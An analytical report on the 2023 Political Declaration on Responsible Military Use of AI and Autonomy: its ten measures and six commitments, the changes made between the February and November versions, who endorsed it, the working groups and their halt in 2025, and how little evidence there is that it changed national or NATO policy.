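# The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy: influence and track record

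## What the Declaration asks of states, and who endorsed it

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, or the Declaration for short, is a two-page statement of how governments believe their armed forces should develop and use AI. States that endorse it make a political commitment, but it is not a treaty and creates no legal duty. The United States launched a first version on 16 February 2023, at a summit in The Hague, and issued a revised version that November. By the end of 2024, 58 states had endorsed it.

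The State Department presented the text, but the Pentagon contributed heavily to it. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy who helped to develop it, later wrote a paragraph-by-paragraph commentary with the army legal adviser Chris Jenks. Their commentary, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023), credits staff of both departments, along with allies and partners. It is a good guide to what the drafters meant, but Steene and Jenks say they aim to promote the Declaration, which makes it a poor guide to the Declaration's weaknesses.

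The United States chose a non-binding text because it already opposed a binding agreement on autonomous weapon systems, meaning weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. A UN expert group has debated these weapons since 2017, and a clear majority of states want a binding agreement on them. According to a note in the American Journal of International Law, *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), the United States prefers statements that apply existing law, which leaves armed forces flexible and implies that the existing law is good enough. A declaration that each state can join or ignore also avoids the expert group's consensus rule, which has kept the group's results modest for years.

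Depp (2023), in *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral*, defended the choice, arguing that norms can respond to fast-moving technology better than a treaty can, and may later become the blueprint for one if enough states accept them. An official of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, which wants a ban, called the February text "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". By contrast, Charlie Dunlap, a retired US Air Force general and military lawyer, attacked it for accepting limits that international law does not require.

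### Ten measures and six commitments

The core of the Declaration is a list of ten measures, lettered A to J.

| Measure | What states should do |
|---|---|
| A | Have their armed forces adopt these principles and put them into practice |
| B | Take steps, such as legal reviews, to keep military AI within international law, and consider using AI to protect civilians better |
| C | Have senior officials oversee high-consequence systems, including weapons |
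| D | Act early to minimise unintended bias |
| E | Make sure that the staff involved take appropriate care |
| F | Use methods, data and documentation that their own defence staff can understand and audit |
| G | Train the people who use or approve a system to know its limits and to resist automation bias (accepting a machine's output without judging it) |
| H | Give each system an explicit, well-defined use and engineer it for that use |
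| I | Test safety, security and effectiveness rigorously throughout a system's life, and check that systems which keep learning stay safe |
| J | Put safeguards against failure in place, such as a way to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways |

Six of the ten measures contain the word "appropriate" or "appropriately", and each state judges for itself what is appropriate. Steene and Jenks defend this on engineering grounds, arguing that testing and safeguards should be stricter when the consequences of a failure are worse. That is sensible, but the discretion also makes it hard for a state to fall short of most of the measures, and it makes Dunlap's worry about overly restrictive commitments seem exaggerated.

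The measures are things that states "should" do. A second list contains what the endorsing states "will" do:

1. implement the measures when they develop, deploy or use military AI;
2. make their commitment public, and release "appropriate information" about how they are implementing the measures;
3. support other efforts to keep military AI responsible and lawful;
4. continue discussions among themselves;
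5. promote effective implementation, and refine the measures or add to them;
6. promote the measures to the rest of the world, including in other forums.

The first two commitments matter most for judging the Declaration, because outsiders can check whether a defence ministry has policies that match measures A to J and whether it has published anything about implementing them. The check is rough, since the text sets no deadline or reporting format and names no body to receive reports. A ministry could also meet the first commitment with policies it wrote before it endorsed the Declaration, in which case the Declaration would have changed nothing there.

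The Declaration's measures apply to every military use of AI. Steene and Jenks insist that "military AI capabilities" is not a euphemism for weapons. The term also covers payroll and accounting software, tools for recruiting and promoting personnel, the fusion of intelligence data, and decision support systems, which analyse data or recommend actions to commanders. Some of the odder wording makes sense only because the term is so broad. Measure D, for instance, refers to "unintended" bias because an army may deliberately set its promotion software to favour air defence officers or people with language skills.

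Paul Dean, a senior U.S. arms control official, described the Declaration's measures as "meta rules" that do not depend on any one technology (U.S. State Department, *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean*, 2024). His example was a state that buys an AI application which its military then uses for a purpose the developers never designed it for. In *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, Kahn (2024) identifies the Declaration's two main strengths as this breadth and the range of states that joined. By contrast, the UN expert group covers only autonomous weapons, and the Bletchley Declaration, agreed by governments at the British AI safety summit in November 2023, excludes military AI.

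### What changed between February and November 2023

The February version had twelve practices and the November version has ten. The drafters deleted one, on nuclear weapons, and moved another, a pledge to keep talking, into the list of commitments. Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, wrote that the states had abandoned that pledge, but it survives as the fourth commitment. The other ten practices all remain, several of them with different wording. Set beside the February list, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduced, the main differences are these:

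| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Keep humans in control of all actions critical to a decision on nuclear use | No mention |
| Human judgment | Appropriate care, "including appropriate levels of human judgment" | Appropriate care |
| Principles | Adopt, publish and implement them | Adopt and implement them |
| Legal compliance | "Effective steps" | "Appropriate steps" |
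| Deactivation | Design systems so that it is possible | One example of a safeguard |
| Exports | Discuss how the practices apply to exports of military AI | No mention |
| Auditing | Auditable methods, data and documentation | Also transparent, to the state's own defence staff |
| Automation bias | No mention | Train people to resist it |
| Protecting civilians | No mention | Consider how AI could improve it |

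Depp judged the changes, apart from the nuclear one, to be improvements or very minor. That is about right for the changes he discusses. On bias, for example, "deliberate steps" became "proactive steps", which mostly replaces the Pentagon's own phrase with NATO's. But he omits the edits that loosened the text most. Under the February version, states were to build military AI so that someone could shut it off, but since November a shut-off has been one option among several. The November version also dropped the phrase about levels of human judgment, although measure G still calls for informed judgments by users and the preamble still refers to a "responsible human chain of command and control".

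The transparency gain is also narrower than it sounds. Steene and Jenks explain that measure F does not require a state to let anyone outside its defence establishment understand or audit anything. The public instead gets information about implementation, which states pledge to release under the second commitment. That pledge seems to be new in November. In the Inside Unmanned Systems summary of the February commitments, states would publicly endorse the practices, use them and promote them, but the summary includes nothing about reporting on the results.

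The most significant provision dropped was the nuclear clause, which called for human control over actions critical to "informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment", language close to that of the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. In April 2023 Depp had expected the clause to be relatively easy to agree on, since no country had said that it wanted AI to control nuclear launches. A year later, Depp reported that many of the states whose endorsement Washington sought felt that agreeing to constrain nuclear weapons would legitimise them. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives the same explanation but cites Depp for it, so it is not independent confirmation. Neither source names the reluctant states. The explanation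 is plausible because Austria, Ireland and Malta, all parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, endorsed the November version.

Deleting the promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons use probably made little difference among the endorsing states. In March 2024 the only ones with nuclear weapons were the United States, the United Kingdom and France, which had already made the same promise in a joint statement. The nuclear-armed states for which the promise would have been new had not endorsed the Declaration. China was one of them. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. China made that statement in direct talks with Washington and without endorsing the Declaration, so it is hard to credit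 the Declaration with it.

### Who joined, and when

At the end of October 2023, eight months after issuing the Declaration, the United States had not announced any other endorsing state, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*. A White House fact sheet of 1 November, *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), listed 31 other countries, which made 32 with the United States. On 13 November, a U.S. State Department press statement with the same title as the Declaration, *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), named 45 countries besides the United States. The total was 47 later that month, as Vergun (2023) reported for the Pentagon's news service in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*.

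After that, growth slowed. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, put the number of endorsing states at 51 on 9 January 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new ‘responsible AI’ declaration*. There were 54 when they held their first plenary in March 2024, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Palayer and Bruun put the total at 58 at the end of December 2024, and no later total appears to exist. Published figures often differ by one because some include the United States and others do not. About four fifths of the 58 had joined within three weeks of the White House announcement, and the other eleven joined over the next thirteen months.

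That pattern is consistent with a text that the United States had already negotiated with friendly states. Depp attributes most of the edits to negotiations with prospective endorsers, and Palayer and Bruun write that weak support for the first version prompted the revision. The revision may not be the only reason states endorsed the Declaration, because the new wording arrived together with months of American diplomacy and a vice-presidential launch, and no public evidence separates their effects.

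More than two thirds of the states on the list of 13 November were European. Four were African (Liberia, Libya, Malawi and Morocco), and none were from Latin America or the Caribbean, although the Dominican Republic had joined by the following March. Horowitz was proud that the group went beyond "the usual suspects", and the African members, Singapore and later Bahrain partly support his claim. But most of the group were American allies or close partners. Depp, who supported the project, warned that talking only to those who already agree "does little to change behavior".

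The states that stayed out matter more than those that joined late. Horowitz said in January 2024 that neither China nor Russia had joined, and Dean confirmed in his briefing that May that China still had not. India, Pakistan, Israel and Norway had not endorsed the Declaration by March 2024. Depp named Norway, a NATO member, and the Philippines as top priorities for American outreach.

The gap is serious because it includes Israel and Russia, neither of which had made any commitment under the Declaration on the dates above. Palayer and Bruun name Gaza and Ukraine as the wars in which reported uses of AI made military AI a pressing subject for policymakers.

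### The Declaration is not the REAIM Call to Action

China has not endorsed the Declaration, though some web pages list it among the endorsing states. They probably confuse the Declaration with the Call to Action, the outcome document of the Hague summit where the United States unveiled the Declaration. That summit was the first on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that the Netherlands began with South Korea. Representatives of 57 governments, including China and the United States, agreed to the Call to Action. The hosts had not invited Russia to the summit.

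The Declaration is an American-led list of practices for states to implement, while the REAIM Call to Action, in Kahn's reading, mostly urges governments to recognise that military AI and its safety are important, without substantial new measures. REAIM also includes companies, academics and civil society, and each summit produces a new document for states to accept or refuse. At Seoul in 2024, 63 countries backed the Blueprint for Action, while China, India and Israel attended but declined to endorse it. Horowitz and Kahn report in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that only 35 countries endorsed the next document, Pathways to Action, at A Coruña in February 2026, and that neither China nor the United States was among them.

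## The 2024 plenary, its working groups and the halt in 2025

The endorsing states held their first plenary on 19 and 20 March 2024 in College Park, Maryland, to discuss how to implement the Declaration. The State Department and the Pentagon organised it, and a university research centre on international security co-hosted it. According to the University of Maryland's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI* (2024), 161 representatives of 60 countries took part, some of them online. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* reported that 46 of the countries had endorsed the Declaration and 14 were observers that had not. Eight of the 54 endorsing states therefore did not take part.

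South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands were among the states that briefed the others on the policies they were developing. Much of the rest of the programme was American. Staff from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office presented its Responsible AI Toolkit, an online guide for officials published in November 2023. Matthew Kuan Johnson, the toolkit's chief architect, said afterwards that allied governments liked how much of the material was open to them. For Johnson, the question was how to turn high-level principles into tests and metrics that a ministry can use to show it follows those principles. Unintended bias also came up repeatedly, because a system trained on skewed data might mistake civilians for combatants.

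Both accounts of the plenary come from people close to it. The university co-hosted the event, and Breaking Defense based its story on interviews with two of the American officials in charge. The accounts are good sources on who attended and what was on the agenda, but weaker on whether any ministry changed its practices afterwards.

### Three working groups

The participants agreed to meet again in 2025 but had not yet chosen a location. Until then, five states would lead three working groups, which divided nine of the ten measures among them.

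| Group | Leads | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | H (well-defined uses), I (testing), J (safeguards against failure) |
| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | E (appropriate care), F (auditable methods and documentation), G (training) |
| Oversight | Austria | B (legal compliance), C (senior oversight), D (unintended bias) |

Measure A, on adopting and implementing the principles, had no working group of its own. The United States took the most technical measures because, as the Pentagon official Madeline Mortelmans put it, it had a "particular comparative advantage" there. Austria's presence in the table is surprising because it also sponsors the UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapon systems. At least one government active on those weapons at the UN therefore saw no conflict between that work and the Declaration.

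The groups' job was to promote implementation through technical exchanges, shared good practice and technical standards, according to Palayer and Bruun.

### What the groups produced

None of the three groups appears to have published a report, a guideline or a standard. Palayer and Bruun describe the groups' tasks in their review of 2024 but mention no finished product. The lack of published work matters most for assurance, because a shared testing standard is probably what a ministry with little AI experience could have used soonest. The groups worked in private, so they may have exchanged useful material that outsiders have never seen.

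On 29 October 2024, a UN side event subtitled "Delivering Concrete Solutions" gave supporters of the Declaration a chance to show results. The description on UN Web TV lists expert-level exchanges, shared best practices and capacity-building (help for states with less experience), but names no document that a group had completed.

*Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* (West 2024) is the only published work with a clear link to one of the working groups. West, a Canadian national security lawyer and former army officer, wrote it to support Canada's leadership of the accountability group, so it is advice to the group and not a product of it. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published the paper with funding from Canada's defence department.

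Much of the paper is about measure E, under which personnel should exercise "appropriate care", a phrase that is not a term in international humanitarian law. West interprets it as requiring commanders and operators to make a conscious decision about a particular system in a particular setting, based on what the system does, their training on it, what they know of the target and its surroundings, and the law. The Declaration contains neither of the two phrases that governments have argued over for a decade, "meaningful human control" and the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment". West finds this unsurprising in a text meant to build consensus, and argues that measures E to G preserve the core of both.

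West then argues that existing law already settles who is responsible when an autonomous weapon commits what would be a war crime. A commander is liable for deploying a weapon without reasonably understanding it, or for failing to act when it goes wrong. The difficult case is an unforeseeable software error, such as a missile that cannot adapt to the battlefield and hits the wrong target. Nobody is at fault, so nobody is criminally liable, but the state that used the weapon must stop using it and pay reparations. West concludes that no accountability gap exists. That depends on whether reparations from a state are an adequate substitute for a person's guilt. Human Rights Watch and other critics worry that investigators would find no person to hold responsible.

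With the law settled, in West's view, the real work is to define what commanders need before they can rely on an AI system. The recommendations come under three headings:

- Predictability: test systems thoroughly and limit how long, how widely and where units use them. West also borrows the idea of "dynamic diligence" from the legal scholar Peter Margulies. A unit should monitor its system continuously, review its performance after each action and be able to override it or shut it down at any time. People should also be able to interpret why it proposed a target.
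- Training: have commanders and operators practise with the system in realistic simulations, and teach them to counter automation bias. The system itself also needs training on data and conditions like those it will meet in battle.
- Discipline: write procedures for reporting, investigating and punishing misuse, and apply them routinely and transparently.

West advised Canada and Portugal to build these into doctrine, adapting what armed forces already have where possible. Some of this is stricter than the Declaration, which does not insist on a shut-off. It is also more useful than the Declaration's own wording, because an inspector could check whether a unit holds after-action reviews more easily than whether it took "appropriate care". But there is no public sign that the accountability group adopted any of it. (West is less reliable on the Declaration's history, dating the first 32 endorsements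 more than eight months too early.)

### The halt in 2025

The groups had about ten months before the Trump administration took office in January 2025. The process then stopped, according to *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, published in February 2026 by Just Security, an online law and policy forum. *AI in the Military Domain*, published there in July 2026, says that the United States "has suspended its efforts despite considerable traction among like-minded states". Neither article cites an official announcement. The second plenary was due in 2025, but no record of it has turned up, so it seems never to have happened.

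However, the United States does not seem to have formally withdrawn its endorsement. The best official evidence is its 2025 submission to the UN secretary-general, *Resolution 79/239 “Artificial Intelligence in the military domain”*. In it, the new administration described the Declaration's measures approvingly, presented the process as a forum the United States had created "in the spirit of collaboration", and counted 58 endorsing states as of March 2025. Websites that list the United States as an adherent therefore have some official support, but it is well over a year old. That October, American diplomats told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that the United States set the "global gold standard" for responsible military AI, but their *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) did not mention the Declaration. The United States appears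 to remain an endorsing state on paper but to have stopped running the process.

The halt may explain some of the missing output, because the working groups were gathering feedback for the second plenary and had no deadline or audience without it. It does not explain all of it, because every endorsing state had committed to continue discussions with the others, and nothing prevented Canada and Portugal, for example, from convening the accountability group without the United States. No public evidence suggests that any of the other four leads tried. Either they did not value the work enough to fund it themselves, or they judged that a group without the United States was not worth having.

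### The wider American shift

The United States changed its position more publicly at the UN. In December 2024, it supported a General Assembly resolution on military AI, sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea, which passed by 159 votes to 2 (Russia and North Korea), with 5 abstentions. A year later, the same sponsors proposed three days of informal talks in Geneva. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States opposed the proposal in committee on 6 November 2025. In December, it was again one of five states that voted against, alongside Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. Palayer, Bruun and Boulanin report in the 2026 edition of their yearbook that the resolution still passed, with 167 votes in favour.

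The United States' *Explanation of vote* said that the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over AI and over American forces, but welcomed engagement with other nations on military AI "outside the UN". The Declaration is that kind of engagement, yet the administration left it idle. This suggests a lack of interest in agreeing norms with other governments anywhere, not just in the UN, which would fit the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026.

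The third REAIM summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, supports that interpretation. The United States had endorsed the outcome documents of the first two summits but refused to endorse the third. Of the 85 countries attending, 35 backed the document at the summit, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dawn. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, reported that the number had reached 40 three weeks later.

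The American refusal only partly explains the drop from more than 60 endorsements at Seoul. Several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. But Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable with the text because its policies were more concrete than before. Their discomfort is a bad sign for the Declaration too, since its working groups were trying to make general principles more concrete.

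### Closed talks, summits or the UN

Supporters of the Declaration's process valued it because only governments took part. Mallory Stewart, the State Department official who opened the plenary, argued that the UN brings together all countries on all issues and REAIM includes activists and other outsiders, while the Declaration let governments discuss military AI with each other in private. Mortelmans added that the aim was to build states' ability to meet the standards, so that the text would be "not just a piece of paper". It is plausible that privacy helped, since a defence official is more likely to admit that a system failed its tests, or that nobody at the ministry knows how to test it, when campaigners and rivals are not listening. But the case for the process rests on the testimony of officials who ran it, and nobody else can check their claims because the discussions were private.

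Horowitz and Kahn want REAIM to absorb some of the Declaration's capacity-building work. They argue that armed forces are adopting AI with "a patchwork of haphazard policies", if any, and need a way to learn from each other. The middle powers behind REAIM could continue this work without waiting for the United States or China. Horowitz promoted the Declaration as a Pentagon official and has some stake in whether its work survives, though he and Kahn concede that the United States will not continue it.

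In *Pathways to Action*, the A Coruña text, REAIM participants endorsed capacity-building for developing countries through regional centres, exchanges of good practice and directories of contacts. The text does not mention the Declaration. RSIS pointed out that it also leaves out a permanent dialogue mechanism and a central network of experts. REAIM's own expert commission had recommended both, and they would have been the closest replacements for the working groups. RSIS thinks states are wary of paying for new bodies, which would also be an obstacle to Horowitz and Kahn's plan.

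Critics object to having so many separate forums. The UN secretary-general's 2025 report on military AI records the view that initiatives outside the UN, while useful, risk fragmentation and could undermine more inclusive efforts. The July article in Just Security likewise warned that scattered talks made states lose focus and momentum. Russia went further and called REAIM "destructive", an attempt by a few countries to impose ready-made solutions. Russia's complaint deserves some skepticism because its preferred venue, the UN Disarmament Commission, works by consensus, so Russia could block anything there.

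Fragmentation burdens small foreign ministries, which cannot staff every meeting, but it is hard to show that the Declaration slowed anything down at the UN. The process's dependence on a single organiser, the United States, did far more visible damage, because no other government was due to take over when it lost interest. REAIM also lost American support, but it has a different host each time, and Kenya has announced that it will host a fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027.

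### What the UN took over in 2026

The UN has so far taken up some of the Declaration's subject matter without adopting any of its institutional structures. The United States had voted against the informal talks held in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, and it sent no delegation. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) called them the first such gathering under UN auspices. Participants considered options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to voluntary exchanges of information, but reached no consensus.

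Most states wanted a new UN process, according to Just Security, and many favoured a working group open to all members. Several suggested that it concentrate on specific topics, such as how to design responsible systems, which is close to what the assurance group was meant to study. On the last day of the talks, the UN's disarmament research institute launched a centre in Geneva that will combine research, dialogue and capacity-building. The centre could help the less experienced ministries that the Declaration's supporters had in mind, but it cannot replace talks between governments.

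The November 2026 decision on autonomous weapons overlaps less with the Declaration. States meeting in Geneva agreed to develop rules for these weapons by 2028, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by Arab News. CNA reported in its version of the story that opposition from the United States, Russia and others weakened the agreement and left open whether the rules will be binding. Even strong rules would leave out most of what the Declaration covers, because they would apply only to autonomous weapons.

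## Did the Declaration change the policies of endorsing states and NATO?

There is little public evidence that the Declaration changed their policies. Most of its measures restate rules that the Pentagon or NATO had already adopted, and when endorsing states describe their own policies, they usually credit other sources. The best evidence of influence comes from Japan, whose government has repeated one of the measures almost word for word, but even that evidence is weak.

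Many armed forces were writing AI policies in 2023 and 2024 anyway, so it is not enough to show that a policy appeared after the Declaration did. A policy is more likely to owe something to the Declaration if it passes several of these tests:

1. Timing: the government adopted the policy after endorsing the Declaration.
2. Wording: the policy contains language from the Declaration that no earlier source explains.
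3. Citation: the policy, or the government's public account of it, mentions the Declaration.
4. Testimony: officials say that they used the Declaration when they wrote the policy.

A citation of the Declaration may be only a courtesy to the United States, so it is weak evidence that the Declaration changed policy. The most convincing evidence would be testimony that the Declaration led to a specific change, but none of the cases below includes any. For individual states other than the United States, the last three columns are based on what each government told the UN about military AI in 2025.

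| Case | Timing | Wording | Citation | Testimony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No, its main policies date from 2020 and January 2023 | No, the Declaration borrowed from them | No | No |
| NATO | Yes, for its 2024 strategy | No | No | No |
| Germany | No, its forces follow NATO's 2021 principles | No | Yes | No |
| Canada | Yes, for its 2024 defence AI strategy | No, closer to NATO's | No | No |
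| South Korea | Yes, for bodies it set up in 2024 and 2025 | No, closer to REAIM's | Yes | No |
| Japan | Yes, for its July 2024 policy | One sentence | Yes | No |
| Austria | No specific policy | No | Yes | Partly, for a working group |

### American policy came first

The United States had to change almost nothing to comply. The Pentagon announced five ethical principles for military AI on 24 February 2020, following recommendations from an advisory board, according to The Diplomat's *US Department of Defense Adopts Artificial Intelligence Ethical Principles* (2020). Under them, military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. JAIC's *A Closer Look*, a summary by the Pentagon's AI centre of the time, gives a sentence on each principle, and much of that wording reappeared in the Declaration three years later, often with the same nouns in the same order. Like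 the Declaration, the principles covered both combat and non-combat uses.

Measure C, on oversight by senior officials, has a different American precedent in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapon systems. The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023, a few weeks before the Declaration's launch. It requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon system before formal development begins and again before the armed forces field it, with some exceptions. Steene and Jenks offer these reviews as an example of what measure C means. The measure applies more broadly, to every high-consequence use of AI, but it does not require a review at any particular stage. For measure B, on legal compliance, Steene and Jenks point to the Pentagon's directive on the law of war.

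The Declaration therefore exported American policy, as intended, so American policy is not evidence of the Declaration's influence.

### NATO had agreed to most of it in 2021

In 2021, NATO adopted six principles of responsible use in its first AI strategy: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. According to the strategy, these came from "Allied approaches", and some allies already had principles of their own. The American principles were the obvious model for several of the six. In *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance*, a white paper from the German defence company Hensoldt and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, Anneken, Burkart, Jeschke and colleagues (2025) also call the American and NATO principles "relatively similar".

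Putting the three texts side by side shows how much they share:

| Measure | Pentagon, 2020 | NATO, 2021 | Declaration, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D (bias) | "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias" | "Proactive steps" to "minimise any unintended bias" | "proactive steps to minimize unintended bias" |
| E (care) | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" | "appropriate care" |
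| F (auditing) | "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources" | "review methodologies, sources, and procedures" | Methods and data "transparent to and auditable by" defence staff |
| H (uses) | "explicit, well-defined uses" | "explicit, well-defined use cases" | "explicit, well-defined uses" |
| I (testing) | "safety, security, and effectiveness" | "safety, security, and robustness" | "safety, security, and effectiveness" |
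| J (safeguards) | "ability to disengage or deactivate" | "steps, such as disengagement or deactivation" | "for example by disengaging or deactivating" |

The Declaration follows the Pentagon on auditing, uses and testing. Steene and Jenks describe measure D, on bias, as based on the American principle and very similar to NATO's.

NATO also influenced the Declaration on measure J. NATO's principle had treated deactivation as only one possible step since 2021, and it shares with measure J the clause "when such systems demonstrate unintended behaviour". When the drafters loosened the February text on deactivation, they probably substituted language the allies had already accepted.

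NATO's text is more demanding than the Declaration in some respects. It covers human rights law, calls for AI applications to be "appropriately understandable", and commits NATO to risk or impact assessments before it deploys a system. The allies also "commit to ensuring" that their AI follows the principles, whereas the Declaration lists things that states "should" do.

For an ally that already took the NATO principles seriously, the Declaration's measures added four main things:

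- oversight by senior officials of all high-consequence systems
- training against automation bias
- checks that systems which keep learning have not lost critical safety features
- a request to consider how AI could protect civilians

If the Declaration influenced NATO or its members, these are the places to look for it.

### NATO's 2024 strategy does not mention it

None of the four additions appears in the revised AI strategy that NATO published in July 2024. The revision reaffirms its 2021 principles and does not mention the Declaration, which most NATO members had endorsed. It does cite the UN General Assembly's "landmark resolution on AI" as something that responsible adoption should reflect. This is presumably the March 2024 resolution, which covers only civilian AI.

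*AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student research project at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that the United Kingdom, Canada, Türkiye and every EU state endorsed the Declaration. With the United States, that makes at least 27 of NATO's 32 members, so the number of endorsing allies was certainly not the problem. A likelier explanation is that all of NATO's members must agree before it adopts a strategy, and Norway, at least, had not endorsed the Declaration a few months earlier. The General Assembly had adopted the civilian resolution without a vote, so no ally could object to it.

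Some of the revised strategy's plans resemble the work of the Declaration's assurance group, but they have an earlier source. NATO wants more standards, assessment templates and shared testing facilities so that allies can tell whether an AI application is safe to use. In 2021 it had already given its planned test centres the job of developing best practices. NATO (2024) also presented the revision as a response to advances such as generative AI, not to the Declaration. As of mid-2026, NATO had no newer strategy that the Declaration might have influenced, and it still presented the 2021 and 2024 strategies as its current AI policy.

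### What endorsing states credit

The best evidence on individual states is the UN secretary-general's report *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), which reprints replies from 31 governments. At least nine endorsing states mentioned the Declaration in their replies: Austria, Germany, Greece, Italy, Japan, Lithuania, the Netherlands, New Zealand and South Korea. The UN had asked about the opportunities and risks of military AI, not the origins of national policies, so a government's silence about the Declaration proves little, and what governments said about their own armed forces is better evidence.

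Germany said it had endorsed the Declaration and was "actively engaged" in implementing it. But when it described the standards its armed forces follow, it named international humanitarian law, the guidelines of a federal data ethics commission and NATO's six principles. German industry may also look to standards other than the Declaration. When Anneken and colleagues reviewed existing principles for military AI, they discussed those of the Pentagon and NATO and a set associated with a British defence laboratory, but not the Declaration.

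Lithuania was more enthusiastic. It called itself "highly supportive" of the Declaration, gave the date it joined and urged other states to join, in line with the sixth commitment. That counts as a small diplomatic success. Italy listed the measures on bias, testing and safeguards. But in their passages on the Declaration, neither government explained what its armed forces now do differently.

Although Canada had co-led the Declaration's working group on accountability, its submission to the UN, *Canada's Views on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, does not mention the Declaration. The submission lists lawfulness, accountability, transparency, reliability, governability and equity as principles, which are close to NATO's six. Canada did ask for future UN resolutions to address automation bias, which its working group covered and NATO's principles omit. The group's work may have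 influenced that request, but automation bias was a familiar problem long before 2023.

France, another endorsing state, did not mention the Declaration either. It told the UN that military AI systems need defined uses, repeated evaluation, and trained operators, which fits the Declaration's measures G, H and I. But France had little need to borrow these ideas, because it had presented a defence AI strategy in 2019, as Grantland and colleagues report, and it has a standing committee on defence ethics.

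South Korea and the Netherlands both mentioned the Declaration, but they had founded the REAIM summits and wrote much more about those. South Korea created a high-level committee on defence data and AI in 2024 and a defence AI policy team in 2025. The timing is consistent with the Declaration having influenced them, but the wording of South Korea's reply suggests a different source. The reply included a pledge to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear weapons, which the November version of the Declaration had dropped. It also called for safeguards against "malfunctions or unintended consequences", which is close to the language of the Blueprint for Action that South Korea had steered through the Seoul summit. The Netherlands mentioned the Declaration in one sentence and did not connect any Dutch policy to it.

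Austria came closest to saying that the Declaration had been useful. By April 2025 it was leading the oversight group with Germany, and it told the UN that the two countries had been helping states share best practices "in formulating policies in this field". This is some evidence that officials discussed real policies with each other, but Austria was describing its own work and did not name a policy that had changed as a result.

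### Britain still has the same gaps to fill

A state's endorsement may be weak evidence that the Declaration changed its policy. The United Kingdom's defence ministry issued a directive on AI, JSP 936, in November 2024, a year after the government endorsed the Declaration. But the directive implements ethical principles that the ministry had published in 2022, so it had a domestic source.

The argument about safeguards continued after the directive. In October 2026, Cole and Wilkinson warned in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that rapid investment in military AI could undermine the security it is supposed to provide. The UK government had just agreed to train its military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data and had announced a partnership on AI and autonomy with the United States. It also planned to spend over $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030. The guardrails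 Cole and Wilkinson want include "mandatory testing and transparency around implementation".

The Declaration was meant to encourage both. Measure I asks for rigorous testing, and the endorsing states promised to publish information on how they implement the measures. The article does not prove that Britain has broken its commitments, since the ministry may well test its systems thoroughly without a general obligation to do so. But almost three years after Britain endorsed the Declaration, informed observers were still asking for both.

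### Did it spread policy to states that had none?

Supporters of the Declaration can reasonably reply that a text restating American and NATO policy can still be valuable if it carries that policy to countries that had none. Kahn made a version of this argument in January 2024. The United States had written its own rules early, but Kahn thought it had missed an opportunity by doing little to encourage other governments to adopt similar ones. Its main forum for sharing practice, the AI Partnership for Defense, had only 16 participating countries. The Declaration reached about three times as many, including Singapore, a leader in AI, and Malawi, which hopes to use AI to speed up its digitalisation. An American official had said at the launch that the aim was "not just a NATO buy-in".

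On this argument, the places to look for the Declaration's influence are endorsing states outside NATO, and Japan is the most promising. Its defence ministry published a Basic Policy on the use of AI in July 2024, eight months after the United States issued the revised Declaration. The policy sets seven priority areas, from detecting targets to administrative work, and treats human involvement as essential. Japan later wrote in its reply to the UN that states should give their military AI "explicit, well-defined uses" and design and engineer it for those functions.

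Japan's sentence repeats the Declaration's measure H nearly verbatim. The ideas come from the Pentagon's 2020 principles, but the Declaration was the first to join them in one sentence instead of putting them under two separate headings. Japan almost certainly took its wording from the Declaration, so this is the clearest sign of the Declaration's influence in any of the replies.

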